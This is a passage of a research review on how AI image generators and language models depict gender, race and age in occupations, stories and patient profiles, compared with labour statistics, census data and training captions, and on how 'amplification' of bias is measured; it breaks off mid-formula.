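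Gupta and Brown also ran a small trial of OpenAI's GPT Image 1, with 20 images for each of five jobs. Men made up 80% of its programmers, close to the 78% in the labour statistics, whereas they made up 97% to 100% of the programmers generated by the Stable Diffusion models. Women made up 30% of GPT Image 1's firefighters, compared with 8% in reality. With so few images, either of the GPT Image 1 figures could be off by nearly 20 points.

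For race, Gupta and Brown report the composition of the images but leave the comparison with the workforce to later research. DeepFace labelled 59.1% of the people white, and they conclude that no model gives "substantially diverse racial outputs by any reasonable measure". However, non-Hispanic white people are 57.8% of US residents, so a reader who takes the US population as the reference would not call 59.1% too high. This comparison is approximate because DeepFace's categories don't match those of the census, and it gives little information about whether other groups' shares match the population.

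### German and Finnish statistics

Unlike audits that find an excess of men, *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) found no increase in gender bias relative to the German Federal Employment Agency's figures for February 2024. BAFIS combines a data set with a website where viewers rate the images. Its 21,140 images were generated from German and English prompts covering 151 occupations, using five models that included Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney v6.1. In technical and engineering jobs, every model except Playground v2.5 showed a smaller male majority than the employment figures did.

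This result seems to conflict with that of Gupta and Brown, who tested one of the same models. The results may differ partly because Klassert and colleagues compared broad sectors rather than single occupations. They sorted the 151 occupations into six categories and matched these as well as they could to the agency's sectors. Errors can cancel within a sector. For example, a model that drew every engineer as a man and every laboratory technician as a woman might match the sector's average while being wrong about both jobs.

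German grammar complicates the comparison further. The standard prompt for an accountant used *Buchhalter*, a masculine noun that speakers traditionally also use for accountants in general. An image of a man may therefore reflect a stereotype or a literal reading of the noun. Another set of German prompts used feminine job titles such as *Buchhalterin*, which would raise the share of women in any average that includes that set.

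*The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared images from two commercial generators with Finnish occupational statistics. Ideogram showed women in 98% of images for occupations where more than 90% of Finnish workers are women, 65% for occupations that are 60% to 90% female, and 48% for balanced ones. All of Ideogram's results fell within the real ranges. DALL·E 3 showed women much less often, in 47%, 9% and 3% of images for the same three groups.

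Klassert and colleagues, however, found an equal gender distribution in DALL·E 3's images. The two studies used different prompts, which may account for much of the disagreement. DALL·E 3 also automatically rewrites users' prompts, as Klassert and colleagues point out, and this may contribute too. Rewriting can add details the user left open, and a company can change how it is done without renaming the model. An audit's result therefore applies to a service as it ran on certain dates with certain prompts, and it may not hold in another study of a product with the same name.

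### Matching a prompt to an official category

Comparing images with labour statistics requires deciding which official category a prompt refers to, and everyday job titles often fit several categories or none. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown combined janitors (29% female) and housekeepers (89%) into a reference of 46% women, which implies that janitors make up roughly 72% of the combined group. A reference weighted so heavily towards janitors is of little use to someone who wants a picture of a hotel room being cleaned. The four Stable Diffusion models produced between 8% and 20% women, which is below all three figures.

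"Scientist" also covers occupations with very different shares of women. Gupta and Brown used the official category for life, physical and social science occupations, which is 48% female. By their figures, women are about 20% of physicists, 50% of biologists and 75% of psychologists. Women made up 1% to 18% of the scientists in the generated images, depending on the model. A model at 18% is 30 points below the broad category but only about 2 points below the figure for physicists.

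If an auditor compares images of scientists with the figure for physicists because the people in them seem to be doing physics, a model that turns every scientist into a physicist will pass. The user asked only for a scientist, and the model narrowed the request to physics, which may be why it shows so few women.

Some job titles have no published statistic. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has no category for babysitters, so Gupta and Brown substituted childcare workers, who are 94% female. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, a collection of generated pictures and videos, found no category for cheerleaders. They also found no published share for models or florists in the 2025 data, because the bureau withholds percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers. Gupta and Brown give a figure of 65% for florists, citing the 2023 data. A benchmark built on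 labour statistics can therefore lose an occupation from one year to the next even if the images don't change.

Rewording a prompt can also change which job it describes. Kamali and colleagues asked Midjourney for 67 occupations twice, once by name ("portrait of a doctor") and once by description ("someone who helps people in hospital"). Men appeared in 82.1% of the images when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when it described it. Switching from name to description changed the image from a man to a woman for thirteen occupations and from a woman to a man for two. Kamali and colleagues interpret this as descriptive wording softening a male default, which may be right, but "someone who helps people in hospital" also fits a nurse, and 87.3% of US registered nurses are women. For that prompt, at least, an image of a woman may depict a nurse rather than reflect less bias about doctors.

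This small test used only one image per prompt, so it cannot estimate the share of women in Midjourney's images of any occupation, but it shows which jobs Midjourney associated with women. When the prompt named the job, 11 of the 67 images showed a woman. Labour statistics give the share of women for eight of those 11 jobs, and women are the majority in seven. The exception is newscaster, which Kamali and colleagues matched to a category that also includes reporters and is 41.1% female.

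An audit can also cover only jobs for which the model generates pictures of people. Naik and Nushi dropped prompts such as "a garbage collector" and "a truck driver", which tended to return containers and trucks without people. Both jobs are mostly male, so leaving them out affects the average share of women in the reference and in the images.

### National, regional and world populations

Moving from US to global figures changed Contreras's results for gender by only a few points, but the choice of place matters much more for race. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* compared faces from eight models, four Western and four Chinese, with the world's population. The researchers prompted the models for a portrait of a person, without naming a place or job. The United Nations publishes the world's population by age and sex, but no direct global statistics exist for race, so the researchers had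 to construct a distribution for it.

They did this by assigning countries to groups. They counted Europe and Northern America as White, Sub-Saharan Africa as Black, and Eastern and South-Eastern Asia as Asian, and put India, Latin America and the rest of the world in a group called Others. For racially mixed countries such as the United States and Canada, they used national census figures instead of a single label. By this method, the world population is about 11% White and 17% Black. These figures are approximate, since the method counts a Black resident of Paris as White and puts Indians and Peruvians in the same category. Better data might change the White share by a few percentage points, but the three models whose faces were more than 80% White would still be far above it.

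The choice of region affects the result more. When the researchers compared the Western models with the US and European populations, the excess of White faces shrank, and some models came fairly close to the regional figures. The effect is even clearer for the Chinese model Hunyuan-DiT. About 90% of its faces looked Asian, which is close to the Han Chinese share of China's population (about 91%). But it is far above the world share, since the Asian and Others groups together make up only 72% of the constructed distribution. Whether Hunyuan-DiT shows too many Asian faces therefore depends on whether "a person" means someone in China or someone anywhere.

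The findings on age do not depend on the choice of region. In six of the eight models, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces, and older adults were underrepresented relative to both regional and global figures. The choice also matters little for gender, because women are close to half of the population in all these places. Four models skewed clearly towards men and two towards women.

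Researchers can avoid guessing at the place by naming it in the prompt. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked three models for a person from one of 50 places, with one of 50 surnames or in one of 50 occupations. They generated 100 images for each prompt and compared the perceived race of the people shown with US census data for that place, surname or occupation. The approach borrows from American discrimination law, where neighbourhoods and surnames have long served as indirect evidence of racial bias.

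Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people more than the other two models did, and it had the largest disparity for Black people in prompts that named a place or a surname. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the census data overall but produced the widest range of skin tones, so a buyer who cares about variety might prefer it.

When a prompt asks for "a person from" a particular county, the county's population is a more natural reference than the world's, but it doesn't follow that the model must draw groups of residents in proportion to their numbers. Mucher and colleagues say they do not try to decide what would count as an unbiased model, and they leave that to the public institutions that might use their method.

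### Newer commercial models

Published comparisons with labour statistics appear to cover older generators than the ones people now use. The paper by Mucher and colleagues dates from November 2026, but Contreras had already tested Imagen 4 Fast in the summer of 2025. Mucher and colleagues also chose fast, cheap versions over the best ones to limit costs. The newest OpenAI model in the audits by Contreras and by Gupta and Brown is GPT Image 1, and OpenAI has since released at least two newer versions.

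Researchers have studied the newer systems, but to answer other questions. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) measured how attractive people looked in images from 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. Their prompts specified race or nationality and sex, so the results cannot show whom these models would draw if those attributes were left open.

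In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as they stood in January 2026. He generated 400 images with each model from each of four prompts: "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Gemini's images were 93.7% women, while GPT's were 70.6% men. GPT's figure depended heavily on the wording, with 99.2% men for "a human being" and 27.5% for "someone".

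DeepFace labelled about 96% of the people in both models' images as white. Balestri gives no population figure for comparison, but this share is far above any plausible one. It is about 38 points above the non-Hispanic white share of US residents and about 85 points above the White share in the constructed world distribution. Labelling errors as large as those other researchers have measured for DeepFace could not explain either gap.

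Balestri's prompts mention no occupation, so the results don't show how these models depict nurses or engineers. But they make it risky to extrapolate from the older audits, most of which found too many men. A generator that returns women 94% of the time for a generic person may also return too many women when the prompt names a job.

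## What do the same comparisons find for generated text?

Language models that write about people at work usually include a higher share of women than the workforce does, while most image generators in published audits show a lower share. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write the opening of a story, giving the main character's occupation and requesting a full name. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, four versions of Gemini and four open models, and each wrote 75 openings for each of 106 occupations. A program inferred the character's gender from the name, and its results matched the researchers' own labels for 98.8% of the 3,000 stories they checked.

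Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of a model's characters. They were at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, while men reached that level in only five. The share of women was higher than in US labour statistics by 14 to 29 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Lawyers, for example, are more often men in reality but were mostly women in the stories.

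Gupta and Brown used the same kind of reference and found that women were underrepresented by 20 to 31 percentage points in images from four versions of Stable Diffusion. If developers adjusted both image and story models to produce more women, the images would move closer to the workforce but the stories would move further from it. The contrast between images and stories would remain if parity were the reference, because women are about half of the workers in the typical occupation on either list.

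### How stories can add women and keep the stereotypes

Chen and colleagues also ranked the occupations by the share of men in each model's stories. They compared this ranking with labour statistics and with a 2003 study in which people rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the fraction of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones score about 0, and rankings that agree on about 80% of pairs score 0.6. Depending on the model, tau was 0.34 to 0.66 for the labour statistics and 0.46 to 0.74 for the ratings.

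Occupations can have the same order by share of women in the stories as in the workforce, and the stories can still contain too many women, because a ranking doesn't measure the overall level. Suppose women make up 10%, 50% and 90% of the workers in three occupations. A model that makes the odds of a female character nine times too high in each will produce 50%, 90% and 99% women. Its ranking matches the workforce, but it overrepresents women in all three occupations. A uniform shift like this can also make occupations that are mostly male in reality mostly female in the stories.

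Preserving the ranking of occupations by their share of women is a fault only under some references, such as an equal split in every occupation, which has no ranking. A model that matched the labour statistics exactly would also reproduce their ranking. For someone who accepts the workforce as the reference, the complaint in the paper's title therefore depends on the finding that the models match people's beliefs about the share of women in each job more closely than they match the actual share.

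All ten models agreed better with the ratings than with the labour statistics, but for GPT-4o the difference was only 0.03. The official categories may also have lowered agreement with the statistics. For example, the ratings separate "writer" and "author" while the statistics combine them, so a model that distinguishes between the two cannot match the official figures exactly.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the surplus of women comes from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. This training uses example answers and people's ratings of the model's responses. They ran the same test on GPT-2 XL, an older model without this training, and 82.0% of its protagonists were men. This fits their explanation, but GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and was trained on different text. Comparing one model before and after this training would be a better test.

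Kirk and colleagues, who studied GPT-2's occupational biases in *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021), asked whether a language model should reflect the inequalities of the labour market or correct them. Reflecting them would mean matching the workforce reference, and correcting them might mean moving towards parity. The newer models in Chen's study produced a higher share of women than either standard would give. In the typical occupation on the list, women are 53% of workers but were more than 80% of every model's characters.

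### Gender in generated worker profiles

*Generating the Modal Worker* covers fewer occupations but uses many more outputs. The researchers asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to profile a worker in each of 41 US occupations, with seven required fields that included gender, ethnicity and salary. They report over 1.5 million profiles, but their counts per occupation (10,000 from each model except DeepSeek, which supplied 1,000) add up to about 1.27 million. Sampling error is very small with either total. The reference was US labour statistics for 2023.

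Most of the models gave nearly every worker in an occupation the same gender. In the median occupation, the more common gender accounted for 100% of DeepSeek's and Mistral's profiles, 99% of GPT-4's and 89% of Gemini's. Entropy, which is 1 for an even split between two genders, averaged 0.66 in the real workforce, 0.45 for Gemini and between 0.15 and 0.30 for the other three. This modal output makes large gaps unavoidable in mixed occupations. If 46% of doctors are women, a model that makes every doctor a woman overstates women's share by 54 points, and one that makes every doctor a man understates it by 46.

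A model's profiles for an occupation usually had the same majority gender as the workforce, but in 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model they did not. In 20 of those 27, a mostly male occupation became mostly female. Women are 23% of chefs in the labour statistics but were between 59% and 100% of the chefs in the four models' profiles. Gemini reversed the most occupations, with ten. Women were 78% of its engineers, compared with 15% in the workforce, and 85% of its software developers, compared with 20%. By contrast, Google's image generator Imagen 4 showed men in 96% of stereotypically male professions in Contreras's audit.

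The researchers' regression separates a uniform shift from exaggeration. In an occupation with the median real share of women, about 36%, GPT-4's share is 10.7 points too high, DeepSeek's 9.1 and Mistral's 6.9, while Gemini's is 7.6 points too low. All four fitted curves are S-shaped, staying low for mostly male occupations, rising quickly in the middle and levelling off near 100%.

The published coefficients give GPT-4 a steep curve, on which an occupation with 20% women in reality has about 7% in the profiles and one with 60% has 97%. Gemini's curve is gentler, with 12% and 67% for the same two occupations. The researchers class the exaggeration of gender as small, or close to zero for Gemini. For GPT-4, that is hard to reconcile with the rise from 60% to 97%.

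Gemini's negative shift seems odd for the model that made the most male occupations female. The fitting method may explain it. The researchers used a robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations far from the general pattern, probably including engineers and software developers. An ordinary regression in their appendix puts Gemini at about 37% women in the median occupation, slightly above the workforce, whereas the robust one gives 28%. The same caution applies to the robust estimate for all four models together, which is 6.1 points too low even though three of the models are too high individually. A simple average across occupations shows a modest surplus of women.

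The profiles also included salaries. In the occupations where the labour statistics allow a comparison, men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women. In the generated profiles, the median gap was zero for three of the four models and $750 for Gemini. This is an error if the workforce is the reference, and correcting it would mean writing lower salaries for women. Few people who want generated engineers to match the real proportion of men would also want this, so they need a reason to use labour statistics for gender but not for salary.

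### Race in the same profiles

On average across occupations and models, the generated text underrepresented White workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. The next table shows each model's gaps, estimated from the fitted curves for an occupation in which the group has its median real share.

| Model | Median share of the most common race | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
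|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | −23.7 | −10.9 | +4.7 | −2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 62% | −44.3 | −10.8 | +6.8 | +12.6 |
| Mistral-medium | 86% | −34.6 | −11.1 | +12.5 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97% | −17.7 | −10.6 | −0.5 | −3.7 |

Part of the shortfall of White workers comes from how ethnicity is recorded. US labour statistics also count Hispanic workers under a race, most often White, so the four shares add up to more than 100%. The models could also give a person several labels, but did so in fewer than 1% of profiles. A model whose generated workers matched the actual workforce would appear to have too few White people if it labelled the Hispanic workers only as Hispanic.

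The size of this effect is uncertain, but a rough check suggests it is large. In the median occupation, White workers make up about 46% of profiles on the curve for all four models together, compared with 79% in the labour statistics. Measured against the non-Hispanic white share of US residents (57.8%), the shortfall is about 11 points instead of 32. The check also replaces workers with residents, so it cannot show exactly how much of the gap is due to labelling.

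Overlapping categories are unlikely to explain the near-absence of Black workers. All four models underrepresent them by about 11 percentage points in the median occupation, where the combined curve puts their share of profiles below 1%. They appear mainly in a few jobs, such as GPT-4's security guards and bus drivers. The fitted slope is lower than a perfect match would give. The researchers would normally classify this as a reduction of stereotypes, but they reject that reading here because the curve is flat only where Black workers are almost entirely missing.

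The models overrepresent Asian workers by 12 points on average, but three of the four underrepresent them in the median occupation. A few extreme results raise the average: the Asian share was 87 points too high among Mistral's biologists and 82 points too high among DeepSeek's librarians. Asian people can therefore be at most 18% of librarians in the labour statistics, so DeepSeek turned a small minority of the profession into a large majority rather than exaggerating an existing one.

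Gemini's average entropy for race was 1.26, close to the workforce's 1.32, while the other three models averaged between 0.62 and 0.83. (The maximum for four groups is 2.) Yet Gemini had the largest shortfall of White workers, so its overall variety was similar to the workforce's even though the groups' shares were very different. It also assigned some jobs almost entirely to one group, making 99.9% of housekeepers and 96.0% of cooks Hispanic.

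### Stories compared with the census

In open-ended stories by older models, White characters were overrepresented. For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024; later version in *Nature Communications*, 2026), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. They wrote 50 scenarios about school, work and relationships, each in two versions. One version had no power difference between characters, such as an American doctor working an overtime shift. The other gave one character power over another or made one depend on the other's help, such as a star student mentoring a struggling one.

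To measure omission, the researchers used only the first version. They divided each group's share of characters by its share in the US census:

*R*(*a*) = *q*(*a*) / *p*(*a*).

A ratio of 1 means the group appears as often as expected from the census, and 0.5 means half as often. When a small group disappears, its ratio falls to 0, whereas total variation distance changes little.

| Group | Median ratio to the census |
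|---|---|
| White | 1.25 to 1.34 |
| Racial minorities | 0.22 to 0.66 |
| Women | 1.07 |
| Non-binary people | 0.10 |

The ranges for race cover the three story subjects and, for minorities, the different groups. The lowest figure is for Middle Eastern and North African characters in stories about work. Its reference is less certain because the researchers had to approximate that group from another source. The figure of 1.07 for women means that about 54% of characters were women, a much smaller surplus than Chen and colleagues found in newer models. Fewer than 3% of the stories about relationships included couples other than a man and a woman.

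Shieh and colleagues inferred race from first names by dividing each character fractionally among racial groups. In their data, 74.9% of people named Sarah are White, so a character named Sarah adds 0.749 to the White total and the rest to other groups. If a model named every character Sarah, the method would count about 25% of characters as minorities, even though none had a name associated mainly with a minority group.

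The ratios may therefore understate how rarely a reader meets a character who seems to belong to a minority. Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders had a ratio of 0.66 in stories about work, the highest for any minority. But the models produced few or no names with more than a 24% likelihood of belonging to that group, so much of the group's measured share must come from small fractions of common names.

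Adding a less powerful character changed who appeared. In the stories about school, the name Maria occurred 550 times in the neutral version. In the version with a struggling student, Maria was the star student 364 times and the struggling one 13,580 times, while Sarah was the star student 10,925 times and the struggling one 5,939 times. Counting the names without their roles gives 13,944 Marias and 16,864 Sarahs, which looks fairly balanced and hides the imbalance within each role.

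Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, searched the same 500,000 stories for nationality. Only 9,710, or 1.9%, mentioned a character's connection to a country other than the United States. This figure cannot be compared directly with the share of foreign-born residents in a census, because a census records everyone's birthplace and a short story may have no reason to mention it.

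### Asking for an attribute or leaving it out

The profiles and the stories measure different things. Zheng and colleagues call the distribution elicited when the prompt requires the model to state an attribute, and spontaneous when the prompt leaves the model free to mention it or not. Spontaneous output requires two numbers. The first, ρ, is the fraction of texts that state a usable value for the attribute. The second, *q*(*a*), is group *a*'s share among those texts. The group's share of all texts is

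ρ × *q*(*a*).

Requiring an ethnicity field brings ρ close to 1, but it may also change *q*, because the model must now include an ethnicity where it would otherwise have omitted one. In AP-Bench, *q* also depended on how many attributes the prompt required.

Both the story study and the profile study tested GPT-4. In the stories, at least 71% of characters were White for every model and subject, while in the profiles, GPT-4's fitted White share in the median occupation was about 55%. Requiring an ethnicity may explain some of this difference, but the studies also used different tasks and ways of identifying race, and possibly different versions of GPT-4. The choice of reference makes the results look further apart than they are, because 71% is too high compared with the census, while 55% is too low compared with the labour statistics, whose White category includes White Hispanic people.

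When models write stories about animals, they often leave the animal's gender unspecified, which a required gender field would hide. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write up to three sentences continuing a story in which a bear, cat or other animal speaks. Across 23,800 stories, 40.6% used masculine pronouns for the animal and 2.2% used feminine ones. Another 38.2% used neutral pronouns, nearly always "it", and the remaining 19% used no pronoun. For gender, ρ is therefore about 0.43, and the feminine share among gendered animals is about 5%. A form with a required gender field would have produced a gender for every animal, but we can't infer from these stories which genders the models would have chosen.

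No census or labour statistics cover talking animals, so Finkley and colleagues used human writers as their reference. In an earlier survey, 1,327 readers of the online magazine *The Pudding* had continued almost the same story, using masculine pronouns in 39.9% of cases and feminine ones in 13.4%. The models' masculine share was almost the same, but their stories had about 11 percentage points fewer feminine animals and about 10 points more without a gender. The survey used only one of the four settings and drew on the readers of one magazine, but the comparison suggests that neutral wording in the models' stories mostly replaces female characters.

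Finkley and colleagues argue that neutrality can therefore erase the people it is meant to protect, and they would prefer models to distribute genders more equally. Across the whole set of stories, masculine animals outnumber feminine ones by about 18 to 1. One could reply that a story about "it" leaves a child free to imagine a girl, but that reply works better for a single story than for the whole set.

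The appropriate measurement depends on the use. A company that generates test customers with a required ethnicity field gets the elicited distribution, so an auditor of that product should measure that distribution. Parents who ask for a bedtime story get the spontaneous distribution. In their case, a share calculated only from texts that mention gender leaves out more than half of the animal stories.

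### Patients

Some generated text overrepresents men, unlike the stories and profiles about work, which overrepresent women. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* compared 250 invented patients from each of two OpenAI models with the UK census. Among patients whose names indicated a gender, 64.7% of GPT-3.5's and 92.8% of a GPT-4 model's were men, compared with 49% of the population.

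The direction of the racial skew can also reverse. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* compares 36,000 short patient case descriptions, written by OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 and covering 18 medical conditions, with published US statistics on who has each disease. Like the workforce reference, these statistics count only people already in the group depicted, in this case people who have the disease. The share of Black patients in the descriptions exceeded the share in the statistics by a median of 44 percentage points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1.

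In a condition where o3-mini's excess was at its median, at least 44% of the patients it generated were Black, also far above the Black share of US residents. One DeepSeek model heavily overrepresented Black people among patients, and another included almost none in most occupations when it wrote profiles. An average over the two tasks could be close to a population figure even though the result for each task is far from it.

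## Do models exaggerate existing imbalances, or do the audits overstate it?

Many audits conclude that generative models "amplify" bias, but researchers use the word for three different findings. The output may be more skewed than the model's training data. It may be skewed in the same direction as the world but more strongly, which is exaggeration. Or it may differ from the world in any direction.

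Suppose women are 70% of the workers in an occupation, 80% of the people shown doing that job in a model's training images, and 75% of the people the model generates for it. The output is more skewed than the workforce but less than the training data. If the model generated 40% women instead, its gap from the workforce would grow from 5 points to 30, but its output would be closer to an even split than either the workforce or the training data.

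Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, warn that a claim of amplification always assumes a baseline, which is often something other than the training data. Their example is the early study by Bianchi's team, which compared Stable Diffusion's images with real-world statistics. Such a comparison cannot show whether the model added to the skew in its training images or only copied it. The difference matters for the remedy, because a copied skew calls for different data and an added one for changes to training or sampling. For any group,

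output − workforce = (output − training data) + (training data − workforce),

where each term is the group's share. An audit based on labour statistics measures only the sum.

### Reversals and uniform shifts

Gupta and Brown call any gap between women's share of the images and their share of the workforce an "amplification gap". But the five largest gaps they list are reversals rather than exaggerations, because the majority gender in the workforce becomes the minority in the images. Women are 74% of real teachers, for example, but 17% of the teachers in Stable Diffusion 2.1's images. Three of the other gaps are for social workers, who are 82% women in the workforce and 20% to 22% women in three models' images, and the fourth is for hair stylists. The data also include real exaggeration, such as for engineers, who are 84% men in the workforce and 96% to 97% men in the images.

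The images showed a larger share of men than the workforce, which Contreras calls amplification. The difference was statistically significant in stereotypically male professions (p = 0.0001) but not in stereotypically female ones (p = 0.15), where the extra men made the images less skewed than the workforce.

A uniform shift towards men would multiply the odds of seeing a man by roughly the same factor in every group of professions. Contreras's averages imply a factor of about 3.1 in the stereotypically male professions, 2.2 in the neutral ones and 1.4 in the stereotypically female ones. This looks like a general shift towards men combined with some exaggeration of existing imbalances, although the calculation is rough because it uses averages over many professions.

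Contreras's amplification score for individual models can hide the difference because it averages the two stereotyped groups. Recraft V3 scores +20% because all its images of stereotypically male professions showed men, although it also showed a higher share of men than the workforce has in stereotypically female professions. Runway's Gen-4, which scores +44%, comes much closer to exaggeration in the strict sense because it was more skewed than the workforce in both groups.

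Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested many more occupations. They generated 200 images per occupation with each of five open models, discarded images without a clear gender, and compared the gender shares for 365 occupations with US labour statistics. The table, calculated from their published counts, gives the percentage of occupations in which the majority gender had a larger share of the images than of the workforce.

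| Model | Mostly male occupations | Mostly female occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

The two Flux models exaggerate existing imbalances in both directions, though more consistently in majority-male occupations. They increased the female majority in most majority-female occupations, whereas a shift towards men alone would have reduced it in nearly all of them. The results for the two medium-sized Stable Diffusion models look more like such a shift.

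The counts don't reflect the size of each change, so a rise from 60% to 61% has the same weight as a rise from 60% to 100%. Reversals also count as reductions. For example, about 40% of US dentists are women, but women made up at least 70% of the dentists in three models' images. Girrbach and colleagues record this as a smaller male majority, although most of the dentists pictured are women.

### Training captions and prompts

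Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, could compare Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with their training data because both models learned from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training images whose captions named the occupation. They also generated 500 images from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used a program to label the gender of the people in both sets.

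Their measure comes from a 2017 paper by Zhao and colleagues. If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* the percentage in the training images, then amplification is

*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|.

A positive value means that the generated images are further from an even split than the training images. The formula ignores which gender is in the majority, so it gives strange results when the majority flips. If the workforce took the place of the training data, Stable Diffusion 2.1's teachers would score 33 − 24 = 9 points of amplification and its social workers 28 − 32 = −4, although both occupations changed from mostly female to mostly male. Seshadri and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out occupations whose majority flips between training and generation, so their averages describe only the remaining occupations.

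They use engineers to show why *T* is hard to choose. Women are 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated ones, so *A* = 40 − 25 = 15 points. But many captions mention gender, while the prompts do not. Women appear in 40% of the training images whose captions contain a gender word, but in only 10% of the rest. If *T* is based only on images whose captions, like the prompts, don't mention gender, *A* = 40 − 40 = 0.

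The two sets of captions differ because people tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the images of female mechanics had a gender word in the caption, compared with 30% of the images of male mechanics. Suppose 20 of 100 mechanics in the training images are women. About 6 of the women and 56 of the men would then have captions without a gender word, so women would be about 10% of that group. A model that had learned the captions perfectly would draw about 10% women for "a mechanic", half their share of the training images.

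Captions and prompts differ in other ways too. A caption with the word "president" may be about the head of a business association or a basketball team, whereas Stable Diffusion usually generated a national leader for "president". Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the 500 captions for each occupation that were closest to the prompts in wording and meaning. The table shows the average amplification relative to the training data, in percentage points.

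| Training captions used for comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar and without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The remaining amplification depended heavily on the prompt. For version 1.4, it was 1.11 points with prompts beginning "A photo of the face of", which chance could explain, but 8.72 points with prompts beginning "A portrait photo of". When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, the average fell to 0.68 points. Part of that result is trivial, because some captions specified the gender and the model only had to follow them. For captions without gender words, amplification was still small, at 2.05 points.

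One could object that this method makes amplification disappear by choosing the most skewed training images as the baseline. The objection is reasonable if the audit is testing whether a model reproduces the variety of its whole training set, which Stable Diffusion clearly didn't. But matched captions are the better comparison for testing whether the model learned what usually accompanies short captions. By that standard, most of the apparent amplification came from a mismatch between the training captions and the prompts.

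This means much of the skew attributed to the model was already in its training data, but a user who types "an engineer" still gets 10% women, while women are 16% of engineers in Gupta and Brown's labour statistics. This 6-point shortfall combines a 9-point surplus in the data with a 15-point loss in generation if the baseline is all the training images, but it is entirely in the data if the baseline is captions that lack gender words. The user sees the same images either way, and being public doesn't make the training data a better target. Seshadri and colleagues note that even a model that only preserves the skew of its data may be undesirable, and they suggest, among other remedies, rewriting the captions to resemble the requests people make.

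Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison with a newer generator, and outsiders usually cannot, because developers seldom publish their training images. Roos and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was also trained on LAION, but did not estimate its training baseline because the matching was too complex. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) still repeats the unadjusted claim that generated images are generally more skewed than the training data, without mentioning the problem with captions.

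### Image models without prompts

Another way to avoid mismatched captions is to remove text altogether. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* trained its own models on two collections of labelled photographs, one of celebrities' faces and one of clothes. An unconditional model takes no prompt and generates images like those it was trained on. The study generated 10,000 images at each stage of training and labelled both these and a set of real images with the same classifier.

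They then measured how much each attribute's share had changed. If *g* is the share in the generated images, *t* the share in the real ones and *r* any reference, the change in bias is

|(*g* − *r*) − (*t* − *r*)| = |*g* − *t*|.

The reference cancels out, so people who disagree about the right target can still agree on this number. But the number doesn't include direction, so it doesn't show whether a model exaggerates an imbalance or reduces it.

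The changes were small. For attributes that the classifier could separate cleanly, such as "Male", they averaged 0.71 percentage points for faces and 0.98 for clothes. Graded attributes, such as "Young" or "Big Nose", changed by at least 3.25 points on average for faces and 4.73 for clothes. The researchers attribute much of this difference to the classifier. Many faces are close to the line between "young" and "not young", so a slight change in the images can move many of them across it. Audits of age may have the same problem.

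Training need not add much skew, then, at least for large models that learn from faces or clothes. A smaller model and BigGAN, an older type of generator, both produced larger changes. The study contains no occupations. Guidance, a common technique for making images fit a prompt, was also excluded because it was expected to affect bias. If current generators do exaggerate what they have learned, the cause may lie in steps after training, such as guidance.

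### Choosing the likeliest group

A model can learn the right distribution and still produce a more skewed one if it favours likely outputs. Suppose it has learned that 60% of the people who fit a prompt are men. Drawing at random in those proportions gives 60% men, whereas always choosing the likelier group gives 100%. Between these extremes, a system can raise each group's probability *p*(*a*) to a power *k* and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

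*q*(*a*) = *p*(*a*)<sup>*k*</sup> / Σ<sub>b</sub> *p*(*b*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

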